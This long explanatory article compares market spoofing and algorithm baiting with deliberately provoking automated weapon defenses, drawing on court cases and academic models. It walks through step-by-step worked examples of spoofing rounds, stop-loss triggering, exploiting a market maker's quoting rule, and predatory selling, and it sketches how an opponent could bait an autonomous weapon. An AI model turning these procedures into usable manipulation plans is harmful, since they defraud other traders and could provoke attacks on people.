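# Spoofing and algorithm baiting as models for deliberately provoking an adversary's automated defenses

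## Order books, automated defenses and the idea of a provoked reaction

Spoofing is a form of market manipulation in which a trader places orders to buy or sell a security with the intent to cancel them before they trade. The orders mislead other traders' programs about supply and demand, and the spoofer profits from how those programs react. US law forbids it. Spoofing works because a program that reacts to a known signal in a known way also reacts when somebody produces the signal on purpose. Armed forces run programs of the same kind. Ship guns, missile batteries and some drones can fire on what their sensors detect, faster than a person could decide, and an opponent who knows what sets them off may have reasons to do so. It is an open question whether the lessons of spoofing apply to these weapons.

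### The limit order book

More than half of the world's financial markets bring buyers and sellers together through an electronic limit order book, a public list of the offers still waiting for someone to accept them. A limit order names a quantity and the worst price its owner will take. It stays in the book until another trader accepts it or the owner cancels it. A market order names no price and trades at once against the best offer waiting. Here is an invented book for one share:

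| Shares wanted by buyers | Price | Shares offered by sellers |
|---:|:---:|---:|
| | $10.03 | 500 |
| | $10.02 | 400 |
| | $10.01 | 200 |
| 600 | $10.00 | |
| 300 | $9.99 | |
| 500 | $9.98 | |

The best bid, the highest price a waiting buyer offers, is $10.00. The best ask, the lowest price a waiting seller accepts, is $10.01. Depth is the quantity waiting at each price. If 200 shares are for sale at $10.01, a market order to buy 300 takes all of them and another 100 at $10.02, which becomes the new best ask. When depth at the best ask is this low, a modest purchase raises the price.

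Traders often reduce the whole book to one number, the imbalance:

I = (B − A) / (B + A)

B is the quantity that buyers want and A is the quantity that sellers offer, so I runs from −1 (only sellers) to +1 (only buyers). At the best prices alone in the table, I is (600 − 200) / 800 = 0.5, a strong tilt toward buyers. Over all three price levels, it is (1,400 − 1,100) / 2,500 = 0.12, which is close to balanced. Anyone who wants to change the value of I that a rival calculates therefore has to know which price levels the rival includes.

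Programs watch this number because it predicts prices a little way ahead. In *Queue Imbalance as a One-Tick-Ahead Price Predictor in a Limit Order Book*, Gould and Bonart (2015) studied ten heavily traded Nasdaq stocks over the whole of 2014. For each stock, they fitted a logistic curve, P(up) = 1 / (1 + e^−(α + βI)), which turns the imbalance I at the best prices into a probability that the next price move is upward. They then tested the curve on data not used for the fitting, against a model that ignores the imbalance. The curve predicted the direction about 50 to 60 percent better for stocks under $50, where the one-cent minimum price step is relatively large, and 10 to 30 percent better for stocks above $100.

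According to *Trade arrival dynamics and quote imbalance in a limit order book* (2013), the next price move is on average roughly proportional to the imbalance but usually well below the gap between best bid and best ask, so a trader who paid that gap on every signal would lose money. The imbalance is more useful for timing orders that a trader already plans to place. *Limit Order Strategic Placement with Adverse Selection Risk* (2016) reports that market participants act on the imbalance when it is strong and do nothing when it is weak, which is close to a threshold rule.

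### A rule from signal to action

One such rule is to buy 100 shares if I is above 0.4, sell 100 if it is below −0.4, and otherwise wait. Rules of this kind have the form a = f(s), where s is the signal the program observes, f is the rule and a is the action. Given the order book above, a program that counts only the orders at the best prices would buy, while one that counts three price levels would wait.

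An automated defense also applies a rule to a signal. The signal might be a radar track with a speed, heading and height, and the rule might be to fire when the track looks enough like an incoming missile and the time to impact is short. In a computer network, the signal is a pattern of traffic, and the action may be to cut off a machine or block an address. PAX's *Increasing Complexity* (2023) similarly defines autonomous weapons as systems that apply force to a target based on sensor inputs instead of direct human input.

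In both settings the program cannot directly observe what the designer cares about, which is whether people really want to buy or whether the object really is a missile. It can only measure something that usually accompanies real demand or a real missile. The designer therefore has to set a threshold that trades one kind of error against another. A strict threshold lets some real missiles through, while a loose one produces false positives, where the system fires at things that are no threat. The number of false positives grows with the traffic. If the software mistakes one friendly aircraft in a thousand for a missile, it will probably make no errors over ten flights, but it can be expected to make about five over 5,000 flights, even though its accuracy is the same.

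### Who supervises the weapon

How much a human can do about such an error depends on the human's role in operating the weapon. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) sets out the categories in the US military's directive on autonomy in weapons. With a human "in the loop", the weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. With a human "on the loop", the weapon engages by itself while an operator watches and can stop it. With a human "out of the loop", the weapon, once activated, selects and engages targets without further intervention.

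Weapons that react automatically have existed for decades. PAX lists Goalkeeper and Phalanx, which defend against incoming projectiles, among the early weapons that could use force in response to sensor input. SIPRI's *Mapping the development of autonomy in weapon systems* (2017) treats Phalanx as a short-range air defense and the American Patriot missile battery as a long-range one. Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, told 80,000 Hours that countries have had automated air and missile defenses since at least the 1980s. A US warship has an automatic mode that its crew can switch on when missiles may come too fast, or from too many directions, for people to respond. He added that armed forces have not used these modes widely in conflicts, so there is little evidence of how they behave in combat.

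The Israeli Harpy is a drone that searches for radar emissions and dives into their source. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems, International Crises, and Anticipatory Self-Defense*, Leys (2020) uses it as his standard example of a weapon that searches, decides and attacks by itself.

American policy permits more of this than people often assume. The Pentagon's directive, last updated in January 2023 as of the March 2026 *Defense Primer*, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". In another paper, the Congressional Research Service (2026) explained that a person can satisfy this requirement by assessing the situation and deciding to deploy the weapon, which may then operate autonomously without a human in the loop. The directive does not cover autonomous capabilities in cyberspace.

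The Pentagon is moving toward looser human supervision of military AI. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg story carried by NDTV in June 2026, reported that the Pentagon had revised its targeting doctrine in April to envision "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official replied that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, an Argentine version of the story in Formosa Deportiva, reported that a presidential memorandum of the same month gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on weapon autonomy, so the 2023 directive may change.

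A human on the loop is a limited safeguard against an automated defense's mistakes. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the United States used Patriot batteries to shoot down Iraqi missiles. Leys recounts that on three occasions the batteries mistook American or British jets for hostile targets. An operator who saw the symbol for a ballistic missile had only seconds to override the system. The Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory body, later judged the Patriot poorly suited to the conditions of that war because its operating protocol was "largely automatic" and the Army had trained its operators to trust the software. In the terms used above, the rule worked as written but the signal was wrong, and Iraq had not deliberately caused the error.

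### The flash crash as a story about accidents

The best-known example of automatic rules driving each other out of control is the stock market's sudden fall on May 6, 2010. At 2:32 p.m., an American mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 stock index, worth about $4.1 billion. Its program aimed to make up 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. High-frequency trading firms, whose programs hold a position only briefly, bought many of the contracts and within minutes were trying to sell them. They passed the contracts back and forth, at one point trading more than 27,000 in 14 seconds for a net purchase of about 200. This raised the volume, and a program that follows volume sells more when volume rises. The futures fell about 3 percent in four minutes, and share prices followed. At the low point, the Dow Jones index was down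 998.5 points on the day, about 9 percent. At 2:45:28, an automatic safeguard at the exchange stopped trading in the futures for five seconds. Prices steadied when trading resumed, and within about twenty minutes the market had regained most of the sudden fall.

Writers on military AI have used that afternoon to illustrate what they call a "flash war". In the 80,000 Hours interview, Scharre asked whether weapons could interact so fast that fighting escalates in ways people struggle to control, and pointed out that war has no referee who can call a timeout. The CNAS summary of his article *A Million Mistakes a Second* (2018) makes the same comparison and warns of accidents that make conflicts spiral. Brown, Gould and Hamilton propose a military version of the circuit breaker, the rule that halts trading on an exchange when prices move too fast, in *Preventing a flash war* (Center for Ethics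 and the Rule of Law).

They rely rather heavily on the crash. They say the Dow fell more than 9 percent in five minutes, but about 300 points of that drop came earlier in the day. They also describe high-frequency programs as the main driver, whereas a 2014 report by the US futures regulator concluded that these firms contributed to the crash but did not cause it. On the military side of the analogy, as of 2020 Leys knew of no case in which two sides' autonomous weapons had set each other off.

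The fund wanted to sell and the trading firms wanted to avoid losses, but nobody planned the crash. A flash war is the same kind of unplanned event, with missiles instead of trades. Yet deliberate manipulation was also part of that market. US prosecutors later charged a London trader, Navinder Sarao, with spoofing it just before the crash.

### Four ways a machine comes to fire

An automated defense can fire against its owners' wishes for different reasons. It helps to sort these by who produced the signal and what that person wanted.

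A malfunction can also produce a false signal, without anyone intending it. In September 1983, a new Soviet satellite warning system reported five incoming American nuclear missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, distrusted the system and thought five missiles made no sense as an opening attack. Ground radars detected nothing, and he reported a false alarm. Scharre comments that an automated system would have done whatever it was programmed to do.

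*AI and International Security* (Puscas, 2023) defines inadvertent escalation as the case in which a state's deliberate acts lead the adversary to escalate, although the state did not intend that. Leys opens with an example from the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. American warships dropped practice depth charges to make the Soviet submarine B-59 surface. The Americans did not know that it carried nuclear torpedoes, and its officers, who had been out of contact with their command for two days, believed they were under attack. The submarine's second-in-command, Vasili Arkhipov, refused to agree to a launch. The Americans had intended to provoke a reaction, but they nearly provoked a nuclear attack instead of making the submarine surface.

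One kind of error can lead to the other. Puscas describes a scenario in which an air defense system mistakes an unusual glare on the horizon for a missile attack and starts launching interceptors eight seconds later. Other states' warning systems then register the interceptors as an attack. She also notes that accidental wars and inadvertent escalation have been relatively rare, because leaders under great tension have mostly looked for a way out. Petrov and Arkhipov, who both had time to think, fit that pattern.

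In a deliberate provocation, the opponent produces the signal and wants the weapon to fire. In one of Leys's scenarios, a militant group puts a targeting radar on a school so that a Harpy will strike the school.

Catalytic escalation requires a third party. Leys imagines a missile battery near a disputed border that malfunctions and mistakes a rival's routine air patrol for an incoming missile. The escalation would be catalytic if a third state that stood to gain from a war between the two had fed the battery a false track. The battery's owner and the rival would each have a real grievance, though neither had done anything to start the fight. Leys writes that the false signal may come from "an adversary or third party", but he gives no historical case.

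All four cases look alike to the battery's crew while they are happening, because the same signal on the screen leads to the same launch. The remedies differ. Better sensors and more testing make malfunctions rarer, but a provoker can study the improved system and look for a signal that still triggers a launch.

### Baiting, concealment and jamming

Leys calls the deliberate cases spoofing, which stretches the word well beyond its market meaning of orders placed in order to cancel them. Baiting is a better name for the wider idea. To bait an automated system is to cause its rule to act because the action itself serves the one who caused it. In symbols, let V(a) be the value to the provoker of the defender's action a, and c(s) the cost of producing the signal s. Baiting pays when

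V(f(s)) − c(s) > V(no action).

Under this formula, baiting can use either a false signal or a true one. A spoof order is a false signal. A trader sends a true signal by actually buying a few shares, knowing that the purchase will set off a rival's program. An army also sends a true signal when it fires a real but cheap rocket to make the other side spend an expensive interceptor.

Most well-known forms of military deception aim for the opposite result. Concealment keeps the signal from reaching the sensor, as when a pilot flies low to stay beneath a radar's view. Jamming drowns the signal in noise so that the defender cannot pick out the real target. Both try to make f(s) come out as "no action", or at least as no useful one. A pilot who hides or jams has failed if the battery fires at him, whereas someone who baits the battery has failed if it does not respond.

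## How a spoof order moves a rival algorithm

A spoofer places a small order that she wants to trade while displaying, on the other side of the order book, a large set of orders that she plans to cancel. In the invented example below, she wants to sell 20 lots (the standard unit of trading) of a futures contract. Buyers want 50 lots at the best bid and sellers offer 50 at the best ask, so the imbalance is zero.

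1. She offers her 20 lots two ticks above the best ask, a tick being the smallest price step the exchange allows. Nobody buys at that price yet.
2. She adds orders to buy 200 lots at the best bid. The imbalance rises to (250 − 50) / (250 + 50) = 0.67.
3. Rival programs recalculate the imbalance. A program that buys whenever it exceeds 0.4 now has its signal.
4. Some of these programs buy the 50 lots at the best ask. Others, which post both a bid and an ask, raise their quotes by two ticks.
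5. The spoofer's price is now the best ask, and a rival buys her 20 lots.
6. She cancels the 200 lots. The imbalance falls back, and the price tends to follow.

She has sold 20 lots at two ticks above the old best ask, a gain of 40 tick-lots (one tick-lot is one tick on one lot). But other traders can sell to her 200-lot bid until she cancels it. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that they sell her all 200 lots, and that she loses five ticks on each lot when reselling them. The expected cost is 0.01 × 200 × 5 = 10 tick-lots, which leaves her 30 ahead. At a 4 percent chance, the expected cost is 40 and she has no expected profit. A spoofer needs to cancel fast because one full fill costs as much as 25 successful rounds earn.

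In a successful round of spoofing, the false orders never trade, and the whole price change comes from other traders' orders. Gayduk and Nadtochiy (2016), in *Endogenous Formation of Limit Order Books*, call this indirect impact and give spoofing as an extreme example. Indirect impact arises when a change in the book gives other traders new information and they change their own orders in response. A market order, by contrast, has a direct impact because it removes offers from the book.

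### Why rival programs respond to the display

The order book usually contains real information, so a trader who ignored it to avoid being fooled would lose that information too. In *Spoofing and Price Manipulation in Order Driven Markets*, Cartea, Jaimungal and Wang measured how often market orders arrived on Nasdaq in October 2017. They call a book buy-heavy when the imbalance at the best prices is above 1/3, and sell-heavy when it is below −1/3. In Intel shares, market orders to buy arrived 0.270 times a second when the book was buy-heavy and 0.051 times a second when it was neutral. Some traders expect the price to rise when the book is buy-heavy, so they buy at the best ask before it does.

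The pattern does not hold for every stock. In Amazon, Google and Baidu shares, buy orders arrived more often in a sell-heavy book than in a buy-heavy one, so a display of false bids might not have attracted buyers there. Tilting a book can also take a large display, because the imbalance passes 1/3 only when the bids are more than twice the asks. A sell-heavy Intel book had on average 1,513 shares at the best bid and 5,833 at the best ask, so a spoofer would have had to add more than 10,000 shares to the best bid, when the average limit order was about 300 shares.

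Cartea and his co-authors then built a model of a trader who has five minutes to sell 30 lots. She can wait with a limit order at the best ask, pay for an immediate sale with a market order, or keep her limit order in place and add spoof bids at the best bid. The model charges her an expected fine for every second of spoofing. Rearranged and simplified, their rule is that she spoofs when

(d₁ − d)n + (λ₁ − λ)m + u > φ.

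Here n is the number of lots she still holds, d is the expected price rise per second, and λ is the rate at which buyers arrive. The subscript 1 marks the values in a buy-heavy book. m is her expected gain from each arriving buyer, u is her expected gain or loss per second from spoof bids that trade, and φ is the fine per second. Since the price rise benefits every lot she holds, a trader with few lots left has less reason to risk the fine.

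The authors ran 10,000 simulations for each level of the fine, using parameters estimated from Intel's trading and lots of one share.

| Fine per second of spoofing | Lots sold by limit order | Lots sold by market order | Lots bought through spoof bids | Extra profit, before the fine |
|:---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 4 cents | 5.9 | 24.1 | 0 | none |
| 2.7 cents | 15.7 | 18.8 | 4.5 | $7.07 |
| none | 24.3 | 15.3 | 9.6 | $12.13 |

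With a fine of 4 cents, she never spoofs. Without a fine, she earns about 40 cents more per share, partly because she pays for fewer immediate sales. She also resells most of her unwanted purchases at a profit, since they come two lots at a time in a rising market, whereas the trader in the invented example bought 200 lots at once.

These profits are probably far too high. With no fine, spoofing raises the price of a share worth about $100 by about 52 cents, but only if the other traders believe the false bids for the full five minutes, which the paper itself calls an extreme case. The more useful result is that a large enough expected fine stops the spoofing altogether, even when every rival is easy to fool.

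### Which books a spoofer can move

Tao, Day and colleagues (2020), in *On Detecting Spoofing Strategies in High Frequency Trading*, begin with a buyer who needs two shares. One share is on offer at 10 and the next at 11, so buying at once costs 21. If she waits, all prices move up by one with probability p̄ and down by one otherwise, for an average cost of 19 + 4p̄. She can also wait while showing a false offer to sell one share, one step above the best ask. The false offer lowers the probability of a rise from p̄ to p. With probability q somebody accepts the offer, and she must buy that share back at a loss of one. Her average cost is then

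C = 19 + 4p + q.

If the price is equally likely to rise or fall, waiting costs 21 on average, the same as buying at once. If the false offer cuts the probability of a rise to 0.4, the average cost is 20.6 + q, so spoofing saves money if q is below 0.4.

The full model gives each of many price levels its own weight in the imbalance. Spoofing is more attractive when the false order is unlikely to trade, when prices react strongly to orders at its level, and when the spoofer wants to buy a lot compared with the depth of the book. It is also more attractive when the book starts close to balanced, because an order of a given size then shifts the imbalance most. The model's results were inconclusive on whether deep or thin markets are easier to spoof.

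A spoofer has reason to place orders away from the best price, where they are less likely to trade. She can spread them over several price levels, which traders call layering, but this works only if rival algorithms take orders at those levels into account.

Tao and colleagues recount that until the end of 2001, South Korea's stock exchange published the total volume on each side of the order book but the volume at each price for only the five nearest levels. This made spoof orders easier to hide, because an order six levels away raised the total without showing other traders its price. The exchange stopped publishing the totals in 2002 to discourage spoofing, and it began showing ten levels instead of five. According to Cartea and colleagues, a study of that market by Lee, Eom and Park found that false orders at least six ticks from the market price moved prices and very rarely traded.

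### When traders expect spoofing

Both models assume that nobody suspects the displayed orders are fake. *Spoofing in Equilibrium* (Williams and Skrzypacz, 2021) shows that spoofing can survive even when traders know about it.

Their model has a market maker, a dealer who quotes prices to everyone. The asset is worth either 1 or −1, measured from its average value, and a fraction α of traders know which. A trader who buys directly pays α, because that is the chance that a buyer knows the value to be 1. A spoofer first places a sell order, cancels it, and then buys. The market maker knows that people do this. But the same sequence can come from two unconnected traders, one who had an honest reason to cancel a sale and one who wanted to buy. In that case their orders point in opposite directions and the expected value is zero. The market maker's price is therefore

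α × s / (s + c),

where s is the share of traders who spoof and c measures how often honest traders produce the same sequence.

With invented values of α = 0.5, s = 0.1 and c = 0.15, a direct buyer pays 0.5 and a spoofer pays 0.2. If twice as many traders spoof, the market maker becomes more suspicious and the spoofer's price rises to about 0.29, which is still below 0.5. The discount disappears only if c is zero, so that honest traders never cancel. Market makers who are fully aware of spoofing can therefore still lose money to it, because they can't tell a spoofer's cancellation from an honest one. Spoofing has also occurred alongside sophisticated traders in simulations of markets with full order books.

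When traders in the model can choose whether to spoof, more of them do so until the gain falls to the expected penalty. Spoofing is most common when the share of informed traders is intermediate. If few traders are informed, the market maker barely changes the price in response to an order. If many are informed, a sale followed by a purchase looks suspicious, because informed traders all trade in the same direction. Spoofing also increases with the number of honest cancellations, so high-frequency traders, who constantly cancel orders for legitimate reasons, unintentionally give spoofers cover.

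Williams and Skrzypacz conclude that penalties can help in ways that warning traders cannot. They get their exact result by replacing the limit order book with simple orders that traders can cancel, but the mechanism seems to require only that some cancelled orders were sincere.

### Navinder Sarao and the flash crash

Navinder Sarao, the London trader whom prosecutors charged with spoofing before the 2010 crash, used layering in the E-mini, the S&P 500 futures contract at the center of the crash. In its complaint against him, the US futures regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC, 2015), described a program that typically placed four to six exceptionally large sell orders at once, each one price level from the next. As the market moved, the program moved the orders to keep them at least three or four levels from the best ask, according to a CFTC release quoted in Pendleton's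 *Flash Crash news* (2015). Other traders could see the orders, but a buyer would have had to clear several price levels to reach them.

On May 6, 2010, Navinder Singh Sarao's program ran for more than two hours before the market's sharp fall, according to the CFTC's *Release Number 7156-15* (2015). Its orders were worth about $170 million to over $200 million and made up 20 to 29 percent of the sell side of the order book, according to the CFTC's *Release Number 7486-16* (2016). Sarao pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud in 2016. He also admitted the CFTC's allegations, which covered manipulation on at least 12 days, in a settlement announced in *Release Number 7480-16* (2016). He made at least $12.8 million from the scheme, according to the Department of Justice's *United States v. Navinder Singh Sarao*.

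No trial tested whether he caused the crash, because he pleaded guilty. In its final order, the CFTC claims only that he "contributed" to an extreme imbalance. The imbalance contributed to a sudden shortage of traders willing to buy, and that shortage, together with other events, contributed to the crash. The criminal complaint, which BrokeAndBroker's *FULL TEXT Criminal Complaint in USA v. Sarao Flash Crash Case* reproduces, calls the imbalance a cause "among other factors". FindKnowDo's *CFTC Publishes Appendix to Motion against Nav Sarao* quotes the CFTC's expert, the Berkeley finance professor Terence Hendershott, who wrote that the program contributed to conditions "that the regulators say led to" the loss of liquidity.

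The original investigation offers little help. James Moser, the CFTC's acting chief economist in 2010, oversaw the agency's report on the crash. He told Treasury & Risk (*Trading Abuses Go Unpunished*, 2015) that investigators had the exchange's entire order book but did not look for spoofing because they were not thinking about it.

Sarao's share of the imbalance can be estimated roughly from published figures. According to the criminal complaint, sell-side depth was more than twice buy-side depth by early afternoon. If sellers offered 200 lots for every 100 that buyers wanted, the imbalance was −0.33. Removing Sarao's 20 to 29 percent of the sell orders leaves 142 to 160 lots and an imbalance between −0.17 and −0.23. On these assumptions, his orders account for a third to a half of the imbalance, and sell orders would still have exceeded buy orders without them. The estimate leaves out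 any honest sell orders that traders placed in reaction to his, which would raise his share. But the regulator's list of manipulated days also includes May 4 and May 5, when the market did not crash, so something else must have set May 6 apart, such as the mutual fund's sale of 75,000 contracts. Sarao probably made a fragile market more fragile, but the regulators' documents don't show that it would have held up without him.

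### Michael Coscia and the proof of intent

Michael Coscia's spoofing was simpler and much faster. The Seventh Circuit opinion upholding his conviction, *United States v. Michael Coscia* (2017), describes one round in copper futures. Coscia placed a small order to sell at 32755, above the market price. His software then entered large buy orders at 32740, 32745 and 32750, and he sold five contracts at 32755. The software then did the reverse, entering an order to buy five contracts at 32750 and displaying 184 contracts for sale, first at 32770 and then at 32765. Coscia bought his five contracts, and the software cancelled the large sell orders. The round took about two-thirds of a second. He repeated it tens of thousands of times over ten weeks in 2011, placed more than 450,000 large orders and made $1.4 million, or about $3 per large order.

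Coscia had noticed from watching his screen that more trading took place when one side of the order book was larger than the other. Jeremiah Park, the programmer he hired, testified that Coscia wanted software that would act "like a decoy", which Park took to mean that it should "get a reaction from the other algorithms". A witness from Citadel, a large trading firm, said the firm lost $480 to Coscia in 400 milliseconds. Another firm, XTX Markets, said its losses were probably in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars.

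Congress made spoofing a crime in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which defines it as "bidding or offering with the intent to cancel the bid or offer before execution". The definition does not include a price change or a deceived trader. Prosecutors have to prove what the trader intended when placing the order. Each count can carry a fine of up to $1 million and ten years in prison, according to Tao and colleagues.

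Coscia argued that his orders were real because anyone could have traded against them, and thousands of trades resulted. He also said that high-frequency traders cancel 98 percent of their orders, so nothing measurable set him apart. The market maker in Williams and Skrzypacz's model has the same difficulty telling a spoofer from other traders. But the court could compare Coscia's small orders with his large ones over ten weeks and examine the software that placed them.

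On the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, 35.61 percent of Michael Coscia's small orders traded, compared with 0.08 percent of his large ones. Only 0.57 percent of his large orders stayed in the market for more than a second, compared with 65 percent of other high-frequency traders' large orders. His average order was about 16 times the size of his average trade, while the ratio for other participants ranged from 0.91 to 2.64. A compliance director at another exchange testified that traders normally use one order size and cancel at one rate.

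The software's cancellation rules were even harder to explain. The software withdrew the large orders after a set time, usually milliseconds, or once the small order had traded completely, or as soon as a large order began to trade. A trader who wants to buy has no obvious reason to withdraw because somebody has started selling to him. The court contrasted these orders with two legal kinds: fill-or-kill orders, which are cancelled unless they trade in full immediately, and stop-loss orders, which take effect only when the price reaches a set level. Both legal kinds are meant to trade if their conditions are met, while Coscia's large orders were designed to avoid trading. The jury convicted him of spoofing and commodities fraud, and the trial judge sentenced him to three years in prison.

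This kind of proof depends on finding a person who planned the cancellations, which is harder if nobody programmed the software to spoof. *Spoofing Order Books with Learning Algorithms*, by Cartea, Chang and García-Arenas, models a market maker's algorithm that learns to spoof. In war, where much deception is lawful, a decoy's owner can admit that it was intended to deceive. The statute's definition of spoofing does not cover a trader who provokes the same algorithms with orders she intends to trade.

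## Baiting algorithms with real trades

A trader can also bait a rival's program with real trades, so that the program's reaction moves the price in her favor. Those trades leave her with a position that loses money if nobody reacts, whereas a spoofer worries that her displayed orders will be filled.

### Momentum ignition and stop-loss orders

Many trading programs buy after a price has risen and sell after it has fallen. To exploit them, a trader quietly buys some shares, then rapidly buys more so that the price jumps, and sells everything to the programs that join in. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Concept Release on Equity Market Structure* (2010), a request for public comment, calls this momentum ignition and describes it as using a series of orders and trades to trigger other traders' algorithms. The trader may quickly cancel some of the orders, as in spoofing, but the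 method also works without cancelled orders.

Regulators were already worried about such strategies. James Brigagliano, an official at the Commission, told a Senate subcommittee in October 2009 that faster market access could help traders who want to "prompt sharp price movements" and profit from the volatility, according to WatersTechnology's *High-Frequency Trading Special Report*.

The Commission's release also describes traders who try to trigger stop-loss orders, which sell at the best available price once triggered. Such an order is about the simplest rule a rival can exploit, since a price triggers a sale. In an invented example, buyers want 200 shares at $10.00 and another 200 at each cent below that, and the best ask is $10.01. Investors have stop-loss orders for 4,000 shares that trigger at $9.90.

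1. The trader places an order to buy 2,200 shares at $9.80, and she is first in line at that price.
2. She borrows 2,200 shares and sells them with one market order. The sale uses up eleven price levels, from $10.00 down to $9.90, and brings an average of $9.95.
3. The trade at $9.90 triggers the stop-loss orders. They sell 1,800 shares to the buyers between $9.89 and $9.81, and the other 2,200 to her at $9.80.
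4. She returns the borrowed shares.

The trader earns 15 cents on each of 2,200 shares, or $330. If nobody has left stop-loss orders at $9.90, the price may recover before she can buy. If she has to buy at $10.01, she loses 6 cents a share, or $132. To break even, she needs the orders to be there in at least 29 percent of her attempts. Stop-loss orders do not normally appear in the public order book, so she has to guess where they are.

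The trader's own sales push the price down, but she can't profit from that alone, because buying the shares back would push the price up again. Her profit comes from the investors whose orders she triggers. Momentum ignition also depends on other traders' orders. If too few programs follow her purchases, she has to sell when there are too few buyers at the price she pushed up.

Describing these strategies is easier than showing how often traders use them. According to *Computer-based trading and market abuse*, the worry that high-frequency traders use their speed for new kinds of abuse "generates much speculation".

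### The day traders and Timber Hill's program

*Jakob Arnoldi on High Frequency Trading*, from Theory, Culture & Society, introduces an article in which Arnoldi uses three cases to show that people try to mislead trading algorithms into making mistakes. Critics of algorithmic trading mostly fear that the machines will manipulate the market. Court records from Norway describe in detail one attempt to mislead algorithms.

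Between November 2007 and March 2008, Peder Veiby and Svend Egil Larsen, who did not know each other, traded shares through internet brokers. Both noticed that somebody was changing the quotes in a few Oslo shares mechanically, and guessed that it was a program. The program belonged to Timber Hill, a firm that specialized in automated trading. According to the Norwegian Supreme Court's judgment in the case, *HR-2012-00919-A* (2012), it usually kept both a bid and an ask in the market all day to earn the difference. It raised both quotes whenever someone bought from it and lowered both whenever someone sold to it, regardless of how many shares were traded.

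In an example of the method with invented prices, Timber Hill bids 99 kroner and asks 101, for 1,000 shares on each side, and every trade moves both quotes by one krone.

| Trader's action | Price paid or received | Timber Hill's new bid and ask |
|:---|---:|:---:|
| Buys 1,000 shares | 101 | 100 / 102 |
| Buys 10 | 102 | 101 / 103 |
| Buys 10 | 103 | 102 / 104 |
| Buys 10 | 104 | 103 / 105 |
| Buys 10 | 105 | 104 / 106 |
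| Sells 1,000 | 104 | 103 / 105 |
| Sells 40 | 103 | 102 / 104 |

He pays 105,140 kroner and receives 108,120, a profit of 2,980. The small purchases lose 20 kroner between them, but they raise the bid enough for him to earn 3,000 on the large block. In general, if the gap between bid and ask is S, each trade moves the quotes by δ, and the trader makes k small purchases, he earns

(k + 1)δ − S

on each share in the block. With enough small purchases, this is always positive. The method also works in reverse, with a large sale, several small sales and a cheap repurchase, and both men used that version too.

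The program's mistake was to move its quotes as much for a trade of ten shares as for a trade of a thousand. If it had moved them by one krone for every 1,000 shares, the four small purchases would have raised the bid by only 0.04 kroner, to 100.04, and he would have lost almost a krone on every share in the block.

The scheme needed thinly traded shares, because other buyers and sellers would have disturbed the pattern. The two men chose Hafslund, Wilh. Wilhelmsen and Odfjell, and usually finished a round within a few minutes. Some rounds lost money, but over the 72 in the indictment, Veiby made 243,000 kroner and Larsen 156,442 before brokers' fees, a combined average of about 5,500 kroner a round.

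The traders repeatedly set off automatic alarms at the Oslo stock exchange, and on March 14, 2008, Odfjell's share price swung so much that the exchange halted trading in it. Kjøde (2010), in *Robotsaken*, reports that the exchange examined well over 100 suspicious episodes. In most of them, three member firms accounted for 80 to 90 percent of the trading.

### Selling ahead of a forced seller

A hedge fund that has borrowed to buy shares may have to sell them when its losses reach a limit its lender has set. Anyone who knows the limit can predict the sale. *Predatory Trading* (Brunnermeier and Pedersen, 2005) models how other traders use that knowledge.

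Their market has a small number of large traders, each with too little capital to hold more than a fixed number of shares. Everyone else is a long-term investor who buys more only when the price falls and doesn't try to profit from price swings. The price is

p = μ − λ(S − X),

where μ is what the asset will be worth on average at the end, S is the total number of shares, X is the number that the large traders hold, and λ is how far the price falls when they sell one share. They can sell only so fast without paying extra. At a certain moment, one or more of them become distressed and have to sell everything, and all the large traders learn who they are.

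In the paper's example, there are 40 shares, μ is 140 and λ is 1. Two large traders hold 8 shares each and may hold at most 10, so the price starts at 140 − (40 − 16) = 116. At time 5, one of the traders becomes distressed.

| Time | Distressed trader's shares | Predator's shares | Price |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 5.0 | 8 | 8 | 116 |
| 5.8 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| 6.3 | 0 | 10 | 110 |

The predator sells alongside the distressed trader, although he wants to end up with more shares. He sells eight shares at an average of 108 and buys them back at an average of 104, earning 32. He then buys two more to reach his limit. If the distressed trader had sold alone, she would have received an average of 112 for her eight shares instead of 108, so she loses the 32 that he gains. The long-term investors neither gain nor lose as a group, because they buy and sell at the same prices.

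The predator keeps selling even when the price is below 110, the level at which it will finally settle. He sells his last share for 101 on average and can buy it back for 100.50, because the other trader's sales are still pushing the price down.

Competition between predators weakens the attack. Each wants to buy back before the others raise the price, so they all start buying while the distressed traders are still selling. Brunnermeier and Pedersen illustrate this with three markets in which a third of the large traders are distressed and the large traders' total holdings and capital stay the same. Their formulas give these results:

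| Predators | Distressed traders | Lowest price | Final price |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 1 | 110.0 | 113.3 |
| 6 | 3 | 112.5 | 113.3 |
| 18 | 9 | 113.1 | 113.3 |

As the number of predators grows, the dip below the final price disappears. The distressed traders still receive less than they would in a sale without predators, because the predators' early selling makes the price fall faster while the distressed traders are selling. Predators who collude can restore the deep dip by all waiting until the forced sale is over.

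Predation fails altogether if the other large traders have enough spare capital, because they then compete to buy the shares from the start and the price rises. With two healthy traders and one distressed one, this happens when each holds less than half of its limit. The distressed trader then does best to announce the sale.

So far the predator has only anticipated a sale that was coming anyway. Predation becomes baiting when the predator causes the sale. In a second version of the model, a trader must liquidate once her wealth falls to a threshold, and predators can push her there by selling. The more failures traders expect, the more wealth each of the others needs to survive. In one example, a loss ruins one of six traders. The other five survive if everyone expects only that trader to sell, but if everyone expects four to sell, the price falls far enough to ruin three more, which proves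 the expectation correct. Predators can bring about the worse outcome by selling together, even when none of them could do it alone.

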